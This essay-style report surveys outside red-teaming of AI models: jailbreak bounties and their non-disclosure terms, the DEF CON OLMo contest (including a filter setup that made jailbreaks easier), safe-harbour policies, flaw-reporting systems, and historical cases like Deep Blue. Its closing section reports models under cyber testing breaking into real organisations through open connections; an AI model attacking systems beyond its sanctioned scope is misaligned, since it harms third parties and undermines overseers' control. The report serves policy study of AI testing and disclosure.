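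On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the original GPT-5.5 terms, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic has also run an invitation-only bounty, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026).

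The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep a universal jailbreak for biology secret. It is a weaker reason for the agreement to cover all findings and communications, because an entrant would help attackers very little by revealing only that the safeguards had failed or that OpenAI took three months to reply. The agreement may be this broad because lawyers find a simple rule easier to enforce, but its breadth also lets OpenAI decide whether the public hears about an embarrassing result.

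OpenAI is more open about ordinary software flaws. Under its 2025 policy, it publishes records of security flaws reported by outsiders in a public catalogue used across the industry, and credits the people who found them (OpenAI, 2025). These records give bug hunters a partial list of past weaknesses to read before they start, but leave out flaws that OpenAI found through its usual internal work.

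### A contest about a model's documentation

An older contest, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, paid participants for showing that OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not behave as documented. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available, or about $15 per participant.

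The organisers deliberately made the documentation too ambitious, saying that OLMo suited all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter, WildGuard, would prevent harmful ones. Participants had to show, with evidence, that a fault was important and contradicted the documentation. Judging faults against the documentation gives outsiders definite claims to test, but a company that had to pay whenever a claim proved false would have a reason to claim less.

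Judging the reports took much more work than the organisers expected, because each one was a small scientific argument. Most went back to their authors at the first stage. Many participants sent a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer, but the judges wanted evidence of a pattern, because any language model will sometimes fail.

The organizers changed the rules during the first day, offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could produce jailbreaks quickly and began submitting them for $50 each, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the $50 reward for jailbreaks. Each refusal annoyed one security engineer, but he kept going, and after several conversations with the judges he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He won $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

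The judges also had to decide which answers were harmful, and the documentation often didn't settle it. An answer that is fine for a student might be dangerous if given to someone with bad intentions, and a picture could be illegal in only some countries. Judging some reports required a lawyer or someone who could recognise the formula of an illegal chemical. The organisers had such people available, but a company that invites reports on every use of its model may not.

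Two of the problems arose because participants lacked information. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had set up WildGuard more permissively than intended. When it detected a harmful request, it asked OLMo to try again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see the setting, and McGregor and colleagues think knowing about it might have helped them. Someone who knew that OLMo wrote the refusals itself could have tested that step directly.

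The other case involved legal advice. The documentation implied that OLMo was suitable for this use, and a policy researcher showed that it gave legal advice readily and sometimes invented the details. The institute had ruled out legal advice in another document, which it hadn't shown to participants. It then corrected the documentation they had been using. The researcher had found a real contradiction, but the institute already knew part of what the researcher demonstrated. A participant with both documents could have spotted the contradiction in minutes and spent the rest of the day on something else.

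The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, a safeguard that many bounties could copy. This kept participants from showing the judges only the failures. In several cases, the judges found that the records didn't support the report. McGregor and colleagues also wanted a public board of accepted reports, partly to reduce duplicates.

### Whether money can replace information

A company that doesn't want to tell bug hunters what it knows could instead pay them enough to search for longer. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for the most important products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least important unchanged, which gives some idea of the cost.

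Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Hunters found about 37% more flaws per month after the change, but the researchers' tests could not establish that the higher rewards caused the overall increase. The evidence was stronger for the most important products, where hunters found three more flaws a month. Reports that Google marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two Google bounties whose rewards hadn't changed had no similar rise.

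The extra discoveries were expensive, though. Before Google raised its rewards, hunters found 9.9 flaws of high or critical severity per month, and afterward they found 15.3. The average payment for one rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. Google's monthly bill for these flaws therefore rose by about $93,000, or roughly $17,000 for each extra flaw. That is more than twice the new average reward because Google also paid more for the flaws that hunters would have found anyway. This calculation assumes that the raise caused the whole increase in discoveries, so the true cost of each extra flaw may be higher.

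Google's higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the newcomers may have moved from other companies' bounties. If so, those companies lost part of what Google gained, and AI companies that raised their rewards together would get less for their money.

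Higher pay would get a bug hunter to try more attacks, and more attempts can make up for some missing information, as they did when researchers pooled many runs of AI agents looking for a hidden objective. But she would still waste time if she repeated work the company had already done.

The size of the reward also affects which faults people look for. A professional who can choose between $172,000 for a software flaw and $7,500 for a way to hijack an agent will probably start with the software. OpenAI may pay more for software flaws because it can repair them more reliably. But the difference also means that bounties are the weakest substitute for developers' information about faults in how AI systems behave, which is the information outsiders most need.

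Prizes for a single winner are even riskier for entrants. If 100 equally good people competed for the original $25,000 biology prize, each would win $250 on average. An academic might have accepted those odds if she could publish her methods, but the non-disclosure agreement prohibited that.

When OpenAI announced the higher rewards in November, it also announced a partnership with Cathedral Systems, a security company whose researchers will work with OpenAI's own staff, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. Cathedral's researchers can presumably ask those staff what OpenAI has already found. The higher rewards partly compensate bounty hunters for lacking that access.

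### Reports written by AI

A bounty also takes up engineers' time at the company, and AI has made this worse. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and the engineer who receives it may need hours to rule the flaw out. Wang and colleagues note that such reports greatly increased reviewers' work in 2025, sometimes to a critical degree. In January 2026 curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty after a flood of unreliable reports, many generated with AI.

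In the earlier worked example, bad reports make dealing with outsiders more work without making leaks more likely or more harmful. A company overwhelmed by bad reports might therefore close its bounty or stop answering strangers even if it didn't fear attackers.

Companies and platforms have tried several ways to keep out bad reports, including making reports more expensive to send. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which studies how such barriers affect companies' profits, cites a deposit scheme at the bounty platform Cantina and a change in Bugcrowd's policy on AI-written reports. For example, if a hunter lost a $20 deposit for each rejected report and earned $1,000 for each valid one, someone who sent in AI-written guesses, 1% of which were valid, would lose about $10 per report on average. A careful hunter who was right half the time would make about $490 per report.

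But if hunters also lost their deposits on duplicate reports, they would lose money as well as time when a company kept its list of known issues secret. A fair scheme would need to return the deposit when a report is correct but the company already knew about the flaw.

OpenAI's new 15% bonus goes to bounty hunters who supply a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which is harder to fake than a description. Clubic points out that OpenAI doesn't present the bonus as a response to AI-written reports, though it should help with them. McGregor and colleagues recommended filtering reports by the sender's track record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. This saves reviewers time but makes it harder for a newcomer with one important discovery to get it reviewed.

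AI could also reduce the work of reviewing reports. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce flaws and to test repairs, according to Pogorelec. A company whose models can check a report in minutes has less reason to turn away hunters it doesn't know, but it may also need them less, since the same models will find many of the simpler flaws first. The company would add those flaws to its list of known issues, and hunters who can't see the list would have more reports rejected as duplicates.

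## Surveys of company policies and of testers' legal risk

OpenAI promised legal protection to bounty hunters who followed its rules. An academic who tests a chatbot outside a bounty program may have no such promise, and she may be breaking the company's terms of service. If she tests whether the model will write hate speech, the company can close her account and could, at least in theory, sue her.

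A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. A company can offer one without revealing anything about its system's weaknesses, so the risk of leaking them is no reason to refuse. It could still worry that criminals would pose as researchers.

### Seven companies in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. None had a safe harbour that clearly covered all good-faith research on how models behave. Anthropic and Meta protected people who looked for security flaws, but reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Cohere had no safe harbour, though its usage policy allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any harmful output immediately.

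OpenAI also protected only security research at first. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it added "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of this protection were still unclear, but OpenAI had made the change within weeks, apparently with little difficulty.

They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, so these cases are hard to check. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing works. The company gave no warning or refund, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, so opening new accounts was difficult and cost hundreds of dollars.

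A researcher who lost an account often couldn't find out why. Of the seven companies, only Google and Inflection gave users any reason when they blocked a request, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

The paper also lists problems the researchers and their colleagues had met in their own work. Some people waited for others to try a kind of test first. Some chose safer subjects, such as text instead of images, or told only close contacts what they had found. Companies' access programmes seemed to favour people who knew employees, and other applicants might never get a reply.

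These observations came from informal discussions, so there is no sample size or response rate. They may understate the problem because the discussions left out people whom the legal risk had put off testing altogether, or overstate it because people who join a campaign for legal protection have probably had worse experiences than most. Researchers' choice of models is more concrete evidence. Longpre and colleagues say that most of this research used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without risking an account, or OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

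### The promises each side would make

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies and researchers exchange promises. A company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under American hacking or copyright law, and would waive any terms of service that prohibited their tests. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would state publicly that they had acted in good faith. It would also try not to penalise their accounts, and would restore any it had closed by mistake.

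In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid harming users, and promptly report what they found. They would usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

A criminal could still claim to be a researcher, but he would have to show that he had followed these rules. Researchers could make this easier to check by registering their plans in advance. If a company's filters flagged an account for questions about nerve agents, staff could look up the owner's plan. The plan would count in her favour if it was to study nerve agent safeguards, but not if it was to study political bias.

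Universities or non-profits could also vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company might accept only a few partners or leave out its critics. They therefore wanted a government-backed research programme to help choose the partners, and didn't want companies alone to decide who had acted in good faith.

A safe harbour would let testers search without fear, but they would still have to work out where to look. The register might help with that indirectly, because a company would know which researchers were studying what and could show the relevant weaknesses to those it trusted.

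### The Copyright Office's decision

Testers in the United States also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing the technical locks on software and other copyrighted works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a petition to exempt research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favour of legal protection.

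The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the office, refused the exemption, partly because the office thought common ways of testing AI didn't break this law anyway. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three of them: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests. The Center sides with the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification, and describes the result as mostly good news.

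The decision helps the academic with the hate speech prompts, since a company that threatened her under Section 1201 would have a weak case. But it doesn't stop the company from closing her account or settle whether she has broken other laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, allows companies to sue people who use a computer without permission. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers doesn't prevent these lawsuits, because it applies only to prosecutors.

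Research that isn't about security has the least protection. A tester who breaks encryption to find out whether an app discriminates against black job applicants may violate Section 1201. There is an exemption for security research, but discrimination usually doesn't count as a security flaw. The next chance to obtain a wider exemption was three years away, in 2027. The Justice Department had said it was exploring protection under the hacking law for people who report AI flaws.

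Account bans seem a more immediate danger to testers than lawsuits. The legal dispute that Longpre and colleagues cite from generative AI is between two large companies. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A graduate student without a newspaper's money for lawyers might drop her project after one letter threatening such a claim.

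### Reporting a flaw to several companies

A tester who finds a flaw also has to report it to someone who can fix it. In 2025 many of the same researchers published a wider proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which more than 30 researchers supported, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre said that people either emailed a company about flaws and heard nothing more, or posted the flaws on social media to shame it.

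Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains the main recommendations. Testers would use a standard report form and follow good-faith rules, and companies would give them legal protection and stop banning their accounts. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. It would also help get reports to every affected company, since models with similar training data or design often share flaws. MIT News adds that the researchers wanted large AI companies to provide infrastructure for outsiders who report flaws.

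The public record, like a developer's own list of known weaknesses, could help attackers as well as testers.

The researchers have since built part of the system. *FLARE-AI* presents an online tool that turns one set of answers into a report for several developers, security agencies and databases. The tool has only six required questions. Its designers compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields each, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

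In the comparison, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's security bounty receive credit for some form of sharing or coordination after a report arrives. But companies may rarely use policies that allow sharing, since the comparison's designers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when a competitor's model could have the same flaw.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. They say their reporting tool delivered reports to only a few organisations when it launched in July 2026. It can save much of that time once more organisations connect to it, but it can't make them act on a report.

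The Frontier Model Forum arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, privately share information about jailbreaks and defences. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) asked the members to use this channel heavily and publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member reaches the others. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

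The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave organisations broad protection from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes. A company could rely on the Act if it warned a rival about a way to steal passwords. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the protection for sharing information about other AI flaws, such as discrimination, is much less clear.

### What companies accepted in 2026

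Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They described the reporting channels for jailbreaks in August 2026, so readers can compare some companies with the situation in 2024.

| Company | Legal protection in early 2024 | Reporting a jailbreak in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Security research and some academic safety research | Private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a non-disclosure agreement |
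| **Anthropic** | Security research, if Anthropic judged it to be in good faith | Similar private bounty; open channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| **Google** | None | Outside its disclosure programme; users can rate an answer or complain that it is illegal |
| **Meta** | Security and privacy flaws, if Meta judged the research to be in good faith | Outside its disclosure programme |
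| **SpaceXAI** | Not compared | Outside its bounty; an email address for safety reports |

A company may accept reports without promising to protect the people who send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is still unclear whether safe harbours apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that contain these protections. None of the five companies clearly offers a safe harbour for all good-faith research on model behaviour, as Longpre and colleagues had requested.

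Anthropic's cyber channel is the best of these for outsiders. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. But it pays nothing, and Anthropic's permission to publish doesn't include a promise not to sue.

The private bounties are much more restrictive. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. The Go experiments somewhat support this restriction, because attackers might use an old jailbreak to find a new one. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is unclear whether participants may report a jailbreak to another developer whose model has the same weakness. Security is a poor reason to stop them, because doing so would leave that developer's model open to attack.

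In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply. Gleave, unlike most researchers, has personal contacts at other companies who listen to him. But they dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

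### Transparency scores

Several groups score AI companies on their openness or safety policies, and some of these scores concern outside testers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

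The questions most relevant to testers include:

| Indicator | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|
| **Bug bounty** | A public bounty that covers the model |
| **Responsible disclosure** | A clear process for outsiders to report flaws |
| **Safe harbour** | A published policy on legal action against good-faith testers |
| **Security incidents** | Disclosure of major security incidents involving the model |
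| **External data access** | Whether a third party has direct access to the training data |

Each question covers only part of what a tester needs. The safe harbour indicator, as defined, measures whether a company has published its policy, not whether the policy protects anyone. The bounty indicator doesn't measure whether bounty hunters can see known issues. A company could satisfy all five without giving any tester its list of weaknesses.

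The average total was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had replaced many of the questions since 2024, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. But some did stop disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't do so in 2025.

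Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very high one. This fits the idea that companies disclose little because their incentives to disclose are weak. Companies also disclosed little about the computing power they used for training. That information, like the figures Anthropic redacted from its first sabotage report, would interest rivals more than attackers. But these scores measure public disclosure, and a company could refuse to publish something and still show it to METR.

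*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment in the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

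Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which open-ended red teaming would help find. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they warn that these documents may not match what companies do. A company can do more than it promises, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access close to that of its own staff. It may also have a reason to promise less, because a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

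The Future of Life Institute's more recent index, from summer 2026, gives a similar impression. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received a C+ for risk assessment, a grade associated with little external input, while Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. However, each grade combines so many practices that it can't show how much a company tells its testers.

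### What people say about companies' motives

None of these studies asked developers why they refuse to share known weaknesses or past records. *FLARE-AI* came closest to a suitable sample. Between June and August 2025 it consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The experts were hand-picked, so the consultation has no meaningful response rate.

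Participants tried early versions of the tool, answered written questions and discussed its design. Some security researchers used it to report real flaws they had found earlier. Testers wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a fault, such as the exact model version. These answers help explain why reports to companies go wrong, but the questions didn't cover what companies tell outsiders. The designers attribute companies' failure to share reports to competition, but their consultation didn't test that explanation.

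Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also makes companies reluctant to acknowledge jailbreaks. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence. In the earlier worked example, a developer shared its list of known weaknesses once a liability law made it bear more of the harm. But if courts mainly punish companies for ignoring faults they knew about, a company may prefer not to have a list at all.

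They offer little evidence for this. OpenAI initially supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, which shows that it cared about liability but not that it ignored any report because of it. Google gives a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google may sincerely believe its explanation even if they are right.

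Their argument about outside pressure is better. Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, but kept its programme for biological and other weapons closed. They conclude that pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. The timing supports them, but Anthropic may have good reason to be stricter about biology, because software companies can often repair the flaws that a cyberattack exploits, while nobody can quickly protect the public from a new pathogen.

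The transparency index provides some evidence of how companies respond when asked for information. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and then spent months discussing them with employees. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of it was only that they didn't use human workers to create training data. Companies had evidently withheld many things they were willing to make public, and they can't have worried much that those things would help attackers or rivals. But the companies chose what to release, so this is little evidence of why they withhold the rest.

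## Cases in which access was refused or misused

In a few disputes a developer has had to explain a refusal in public, which no company has yet done in response to a survey. One of the oldest concerns the six-game match in May 1997 in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. IBM had declined to show Kasparov the games the machine played in preparation. He was an unusual outside tester because he was looking for weaknesses in order to win, and IBM could be quite sure he would exploit anything it told him.

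### What Kasparov asked for

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in February 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes how he lost the first game, studied the program's play, found weaknesses and used them to win three of the other five games and draw two. Most experts expected him to win the rematch comfortably.

IBM then rebuilt Deep Blue with remade chess chips, doubled its speed to about 200 million positions per second, and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to test the program full-time. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, played exhibition games around the country, but Kasparov had no games by the full machine to study. He prepared using the standard advice for playing computers, which was to play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. Kasparov wrote in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH* that this worked only in the first game.

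Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, gave IBM's reasons in a talk. The account is second-hand but detailed, and comes from an audience member's summary on an internet forum (Price (1998), in *Deep Blue -- Part II*). Hsu said that before the 1996 match there was almost nothing to share, because the team had assembled the machine only two weeks earlier. Before the rematch, the team had time to play some games for Kasparov, but it decided to refuse any request that would have made him a laughing stock if made in a world championship match, where no contender hands over his practice games. Hsu added that Kasparov could study old games by Deep Thought, the machine's predecessor.

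Price told Hsu that the old games were of little use and that IBM had prepared Deep Blue's openings from Kasparov's own games. The comparison with a human contender seems weak because the rebuilt Deep Blue had no public record of past games. A contender keeps his recent practice secret, but anyone can look up his years of tournament games.

The practice games themselves gave IBM a better reason to refuse access. According to Price, Benjamin mostly played Deep Blue Junior, taking back moves until he found a way to beat it. He then explained the weakness to the programmers, who adjusted the program. A record of these sessions would have been close to a developer's file of known and patched weaknesses, and Kasparov could have looked for variants of each one, as attackers did with Go programs. Sharing this record, a military secret in Swire's terms, would have made the match fairer and its result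 more convincing, but it would also have made IBM more likely to lose the match and the $700,000 winner's prize.

### The logs

After the fifth game, Kasparov demanded that the arbiter seal the logs of the computer's calculations so that he could examine them once the match was over, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*. The sealed logs couldn't have helped him win, so IBM's reason for withholding the practice games didn't apply to them.

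At the press conference after the last game, Kasparov complained that IBM had resisted showing him the printouts. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997) reports that the IBM team's leader, C.J. Tan, promised to publish the logs in journals soon. After the match, IBM gave Kasparov the log of the second game, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. About two weeks later, Kasparov wrote that he still hadn't received the complete printouts. He admitted that he had accepted the conditions of the match and said he didn't want anyone to take his complaints as an excuse.

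IBM later put logs on its website. The logs could not have settled every question because, as Hsu told his audience, the machine had no way to record what all its chess processors were doing.

These requests were separate from Kasparov's accusations. In the second game Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and played a quiet move that he thought only a top human would find. He hinted that a person had intervened, comparing the move to Diego Maradona's illegal handball goal of 1986. Chabris reports that the appeals committee and almost all independent observers found no cheating. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute the move to the program running into trouble with its first choice and spending about 15 minutes instead of the usual three. In 2016 Kasparov said that his respect for the Deep Blue team had grown. Although the accusation was wrong, his request for the logs was reasonable, and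 giving them to the arbiter early might have settled the matter before the match ended.

A fault that IBM already knew about may have added to the confusion. Late in the first game, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue couldn't choose a move and a fail-safe picked one at random. Murray Campbell, one of its programmers, later said that the team had seen this bug in a test game earlier that year, and that the move may have led Kasparov to misjudge what the machine could do. Knowing about the bug might have stopped him from reading too much into the move, though it is hard to see how he could have exploited it.

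By October IBM had turned down another match and retired Deep Blue. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Nobody could now use the machine's weaknesses to beat it, so IBM had lost its best reason for secrecy. In 1998 Hsu still had no plans to publish how the program evaluated positions. Price reports that the subject would need a massive book, that only a handful of people would read it, and that Hsu was busy writing a different one.

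IBM seems to have kept quiet before the match because it feared that anything it disclosed would be exploited, and afterwards partly because explaining the program was a lot of work for little reward, as it had already had its publicity. Schaeffer and Plaat cite IBM's reported estimate that even the 1996 match, which it lost, brought over $250 million worth of free advertising.

### Opponents who could study the program

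Later human players often had more to work with.

| Match | What the human side could study | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| **Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1996** | The program's play as the match went on | Won 4–2 |
| **Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1997** | No earlier games by the rebuilt machine | Lost 3½–2½ |
| **Vladimir Kramnik and Deep Fritz, 2002** | A copy of the program before the match | Drew 4–4 |
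| **Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, 2016** | Published games by an older version | Lost 4–1 |
| **Ke Jie and AlphaGo, 2017** | 60 online games by a recent version | Lost 3–0 |
| **Public teams and OpenAI Five, 2019** | Repeated games against the program | Won 42 of 7,257 games |

Kramnik, who had taken the classical world title from Kasparov, could practise at home against the chess program he was going to play. He won the second and third games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that the program couldn't detect in advance. He lost the fifth game through a blunder and resigned the sixth after an ambitious sacrifice. Access may have helped him find a strategy, but he could still depart from it or make mistakes.

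Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, had outdated information about AlphaGo when he played it in March 2016. Google DeepMind's program had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in a private match the previous October, and DeepMind published the games in January. Lee judged from them that he would win easily. But AlphaGo had improved a great deal by March, and he lost the first three games before winning the fourth. The old games probably harmed him somewhat by making him overconfident. A tester who gets last year's list of weaknesses could also be misled, either by hunting for faults that are gone or by assuming that the remaining faults are still as mild as they were.

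DeepMind also hired Fan to help find AlphaGo's weaknesses before the match with Lee, much as IBM had hired Benjamin. Both companies thought it worthwhile to let a strong player practice at length against their program, but they gave that access to someone working for them, on terms they set, and not to the opponent.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI built to play the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it online for a few days, partly to learn whether anyone could find a way to beat it reliably. According to OpenAI, 29 teams won a total of 42 games, so at least 13 of the wins came from teams that had already beaten it once. Some of those teams may have found a weakness they could use again, or they may just have been very good.

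Players in this event had only black-box access and no list of faults, but they could try again as often as time allowed. OpenAI had little reason to refuse this, because it had no further championship to lose and a player who found a trick could only use it to win a video game. In return, OpenAI got thousands of tests by people who badly wanted to win.

The table can't show how much the access helped, partly because AlphaGo was a far stronger opponent for Ke than Deep Fritz was for Kramnik. Ke lost every game despite having more recent games to study than Lee. The clearest evidence is still Kasparov's recovery in 1996, when he improved against the same program within a week, but some of that improvement may have come from settling his nerves after a shocking first game.

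### LLaMA and Sora

Developers usually worry that outsiders will pass on what they receive. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta approved applicants case by case and allowed only non-commercial use. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

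Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process for LLaMA, but it kept sharing the models with researchers. It couldn't take back the leaked weights. In June 2023, two US senators warned Meta that criminals could use the model for spam, fraud and malware. Their fear was reasonable, though no serious harm seems to have been publicly traced to the leak. Such harm would be hard to trace because Meta released the next version, Llama 2, free to almost everyone in July.

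Meta stood to gain a lot from sharing its models. Longpre and colleagues found that outside researchers studied them. Programmers also built tools for them. Meta opened its next model more widely, which suggests that it thought these benefits outweighed the risk of misuse, or at least that the leak hadn't worried it much.

In 2024 OpenAI gave several hundred artists free early access to Sora, its then-unreleased video generator, but they needed OpenAI's approval to share the videos they made. In November a group of them put up a public page on Hugging Face that let anyone generate videos through the testers' access. OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours later.

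The group said that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback. The public could briefly use Sora but did not get its weights or any account of its safeguards. Someone could have made a misleading video in that time, but the main damage seems to have been to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI released Sora to paying customers in December.

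OpenAI's terms probably made this leak more likely. An artist who was paid for testing and free to criticise the product in public would have had less to protest about. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a leak was fixed, but a company can change it by treating testers differently. Strict control over publication may even raise it, if angry testers are left with no permitted way to complain.

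### Contractors and open doors in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to 40 large technology firms because it feared hackers would use it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP story, cites Bloomberg's report that a small group from a private online forum reached the model through the computer system Anthropic reserves for outside vendors. The group reportedly used several methods, including the access one member had as a worker at an Anthropic contractor.

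Anthropic confirmed the investigation but not these details. If they are right, the group could have used Mythos to search for security holes in other people's software, which Anthropic wanted to prevent. The story doesn't report any attack. Anthropic gives vendors access because they help it develop its models, so it can't simply stop doing so. It can give each worker less access, end that access when the job ends, and watch for unusual account activity.

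The contractor's access seems to have let people use a model, as in the Sora case. Neither that access nor the leak of LLaMA's weights is known to have exposed a file of the model's weaknesses. These cases are therefore better evidence of the risks of sharing models than of sharing documents.

Documents can also leak without being shared with any outsider. In March 2026, Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public because its publishing system made uploads public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The files included draft announcements of Mythos, which described its hacking abilities as far ahead of those of any other model. Refusing to brief testers avoids only the risk that testers add, which may be a small part of the total if a company's own systems are leaky.

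### Tests that reached real organisations

During the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations while outsiders were testing them. At first these looked like separate accidents. In August, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that three of the companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular. By September, Irregular was describing breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

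A cybersecurity test usually gives a model an imitation company to attack, on machines that should have no connection to the internet. If the tester leaves a connection open, the model may find a real company's computers and attack those too. This can happen without any plan to escape, if the model doesn't recognize that the target is real or attacks it regardless.

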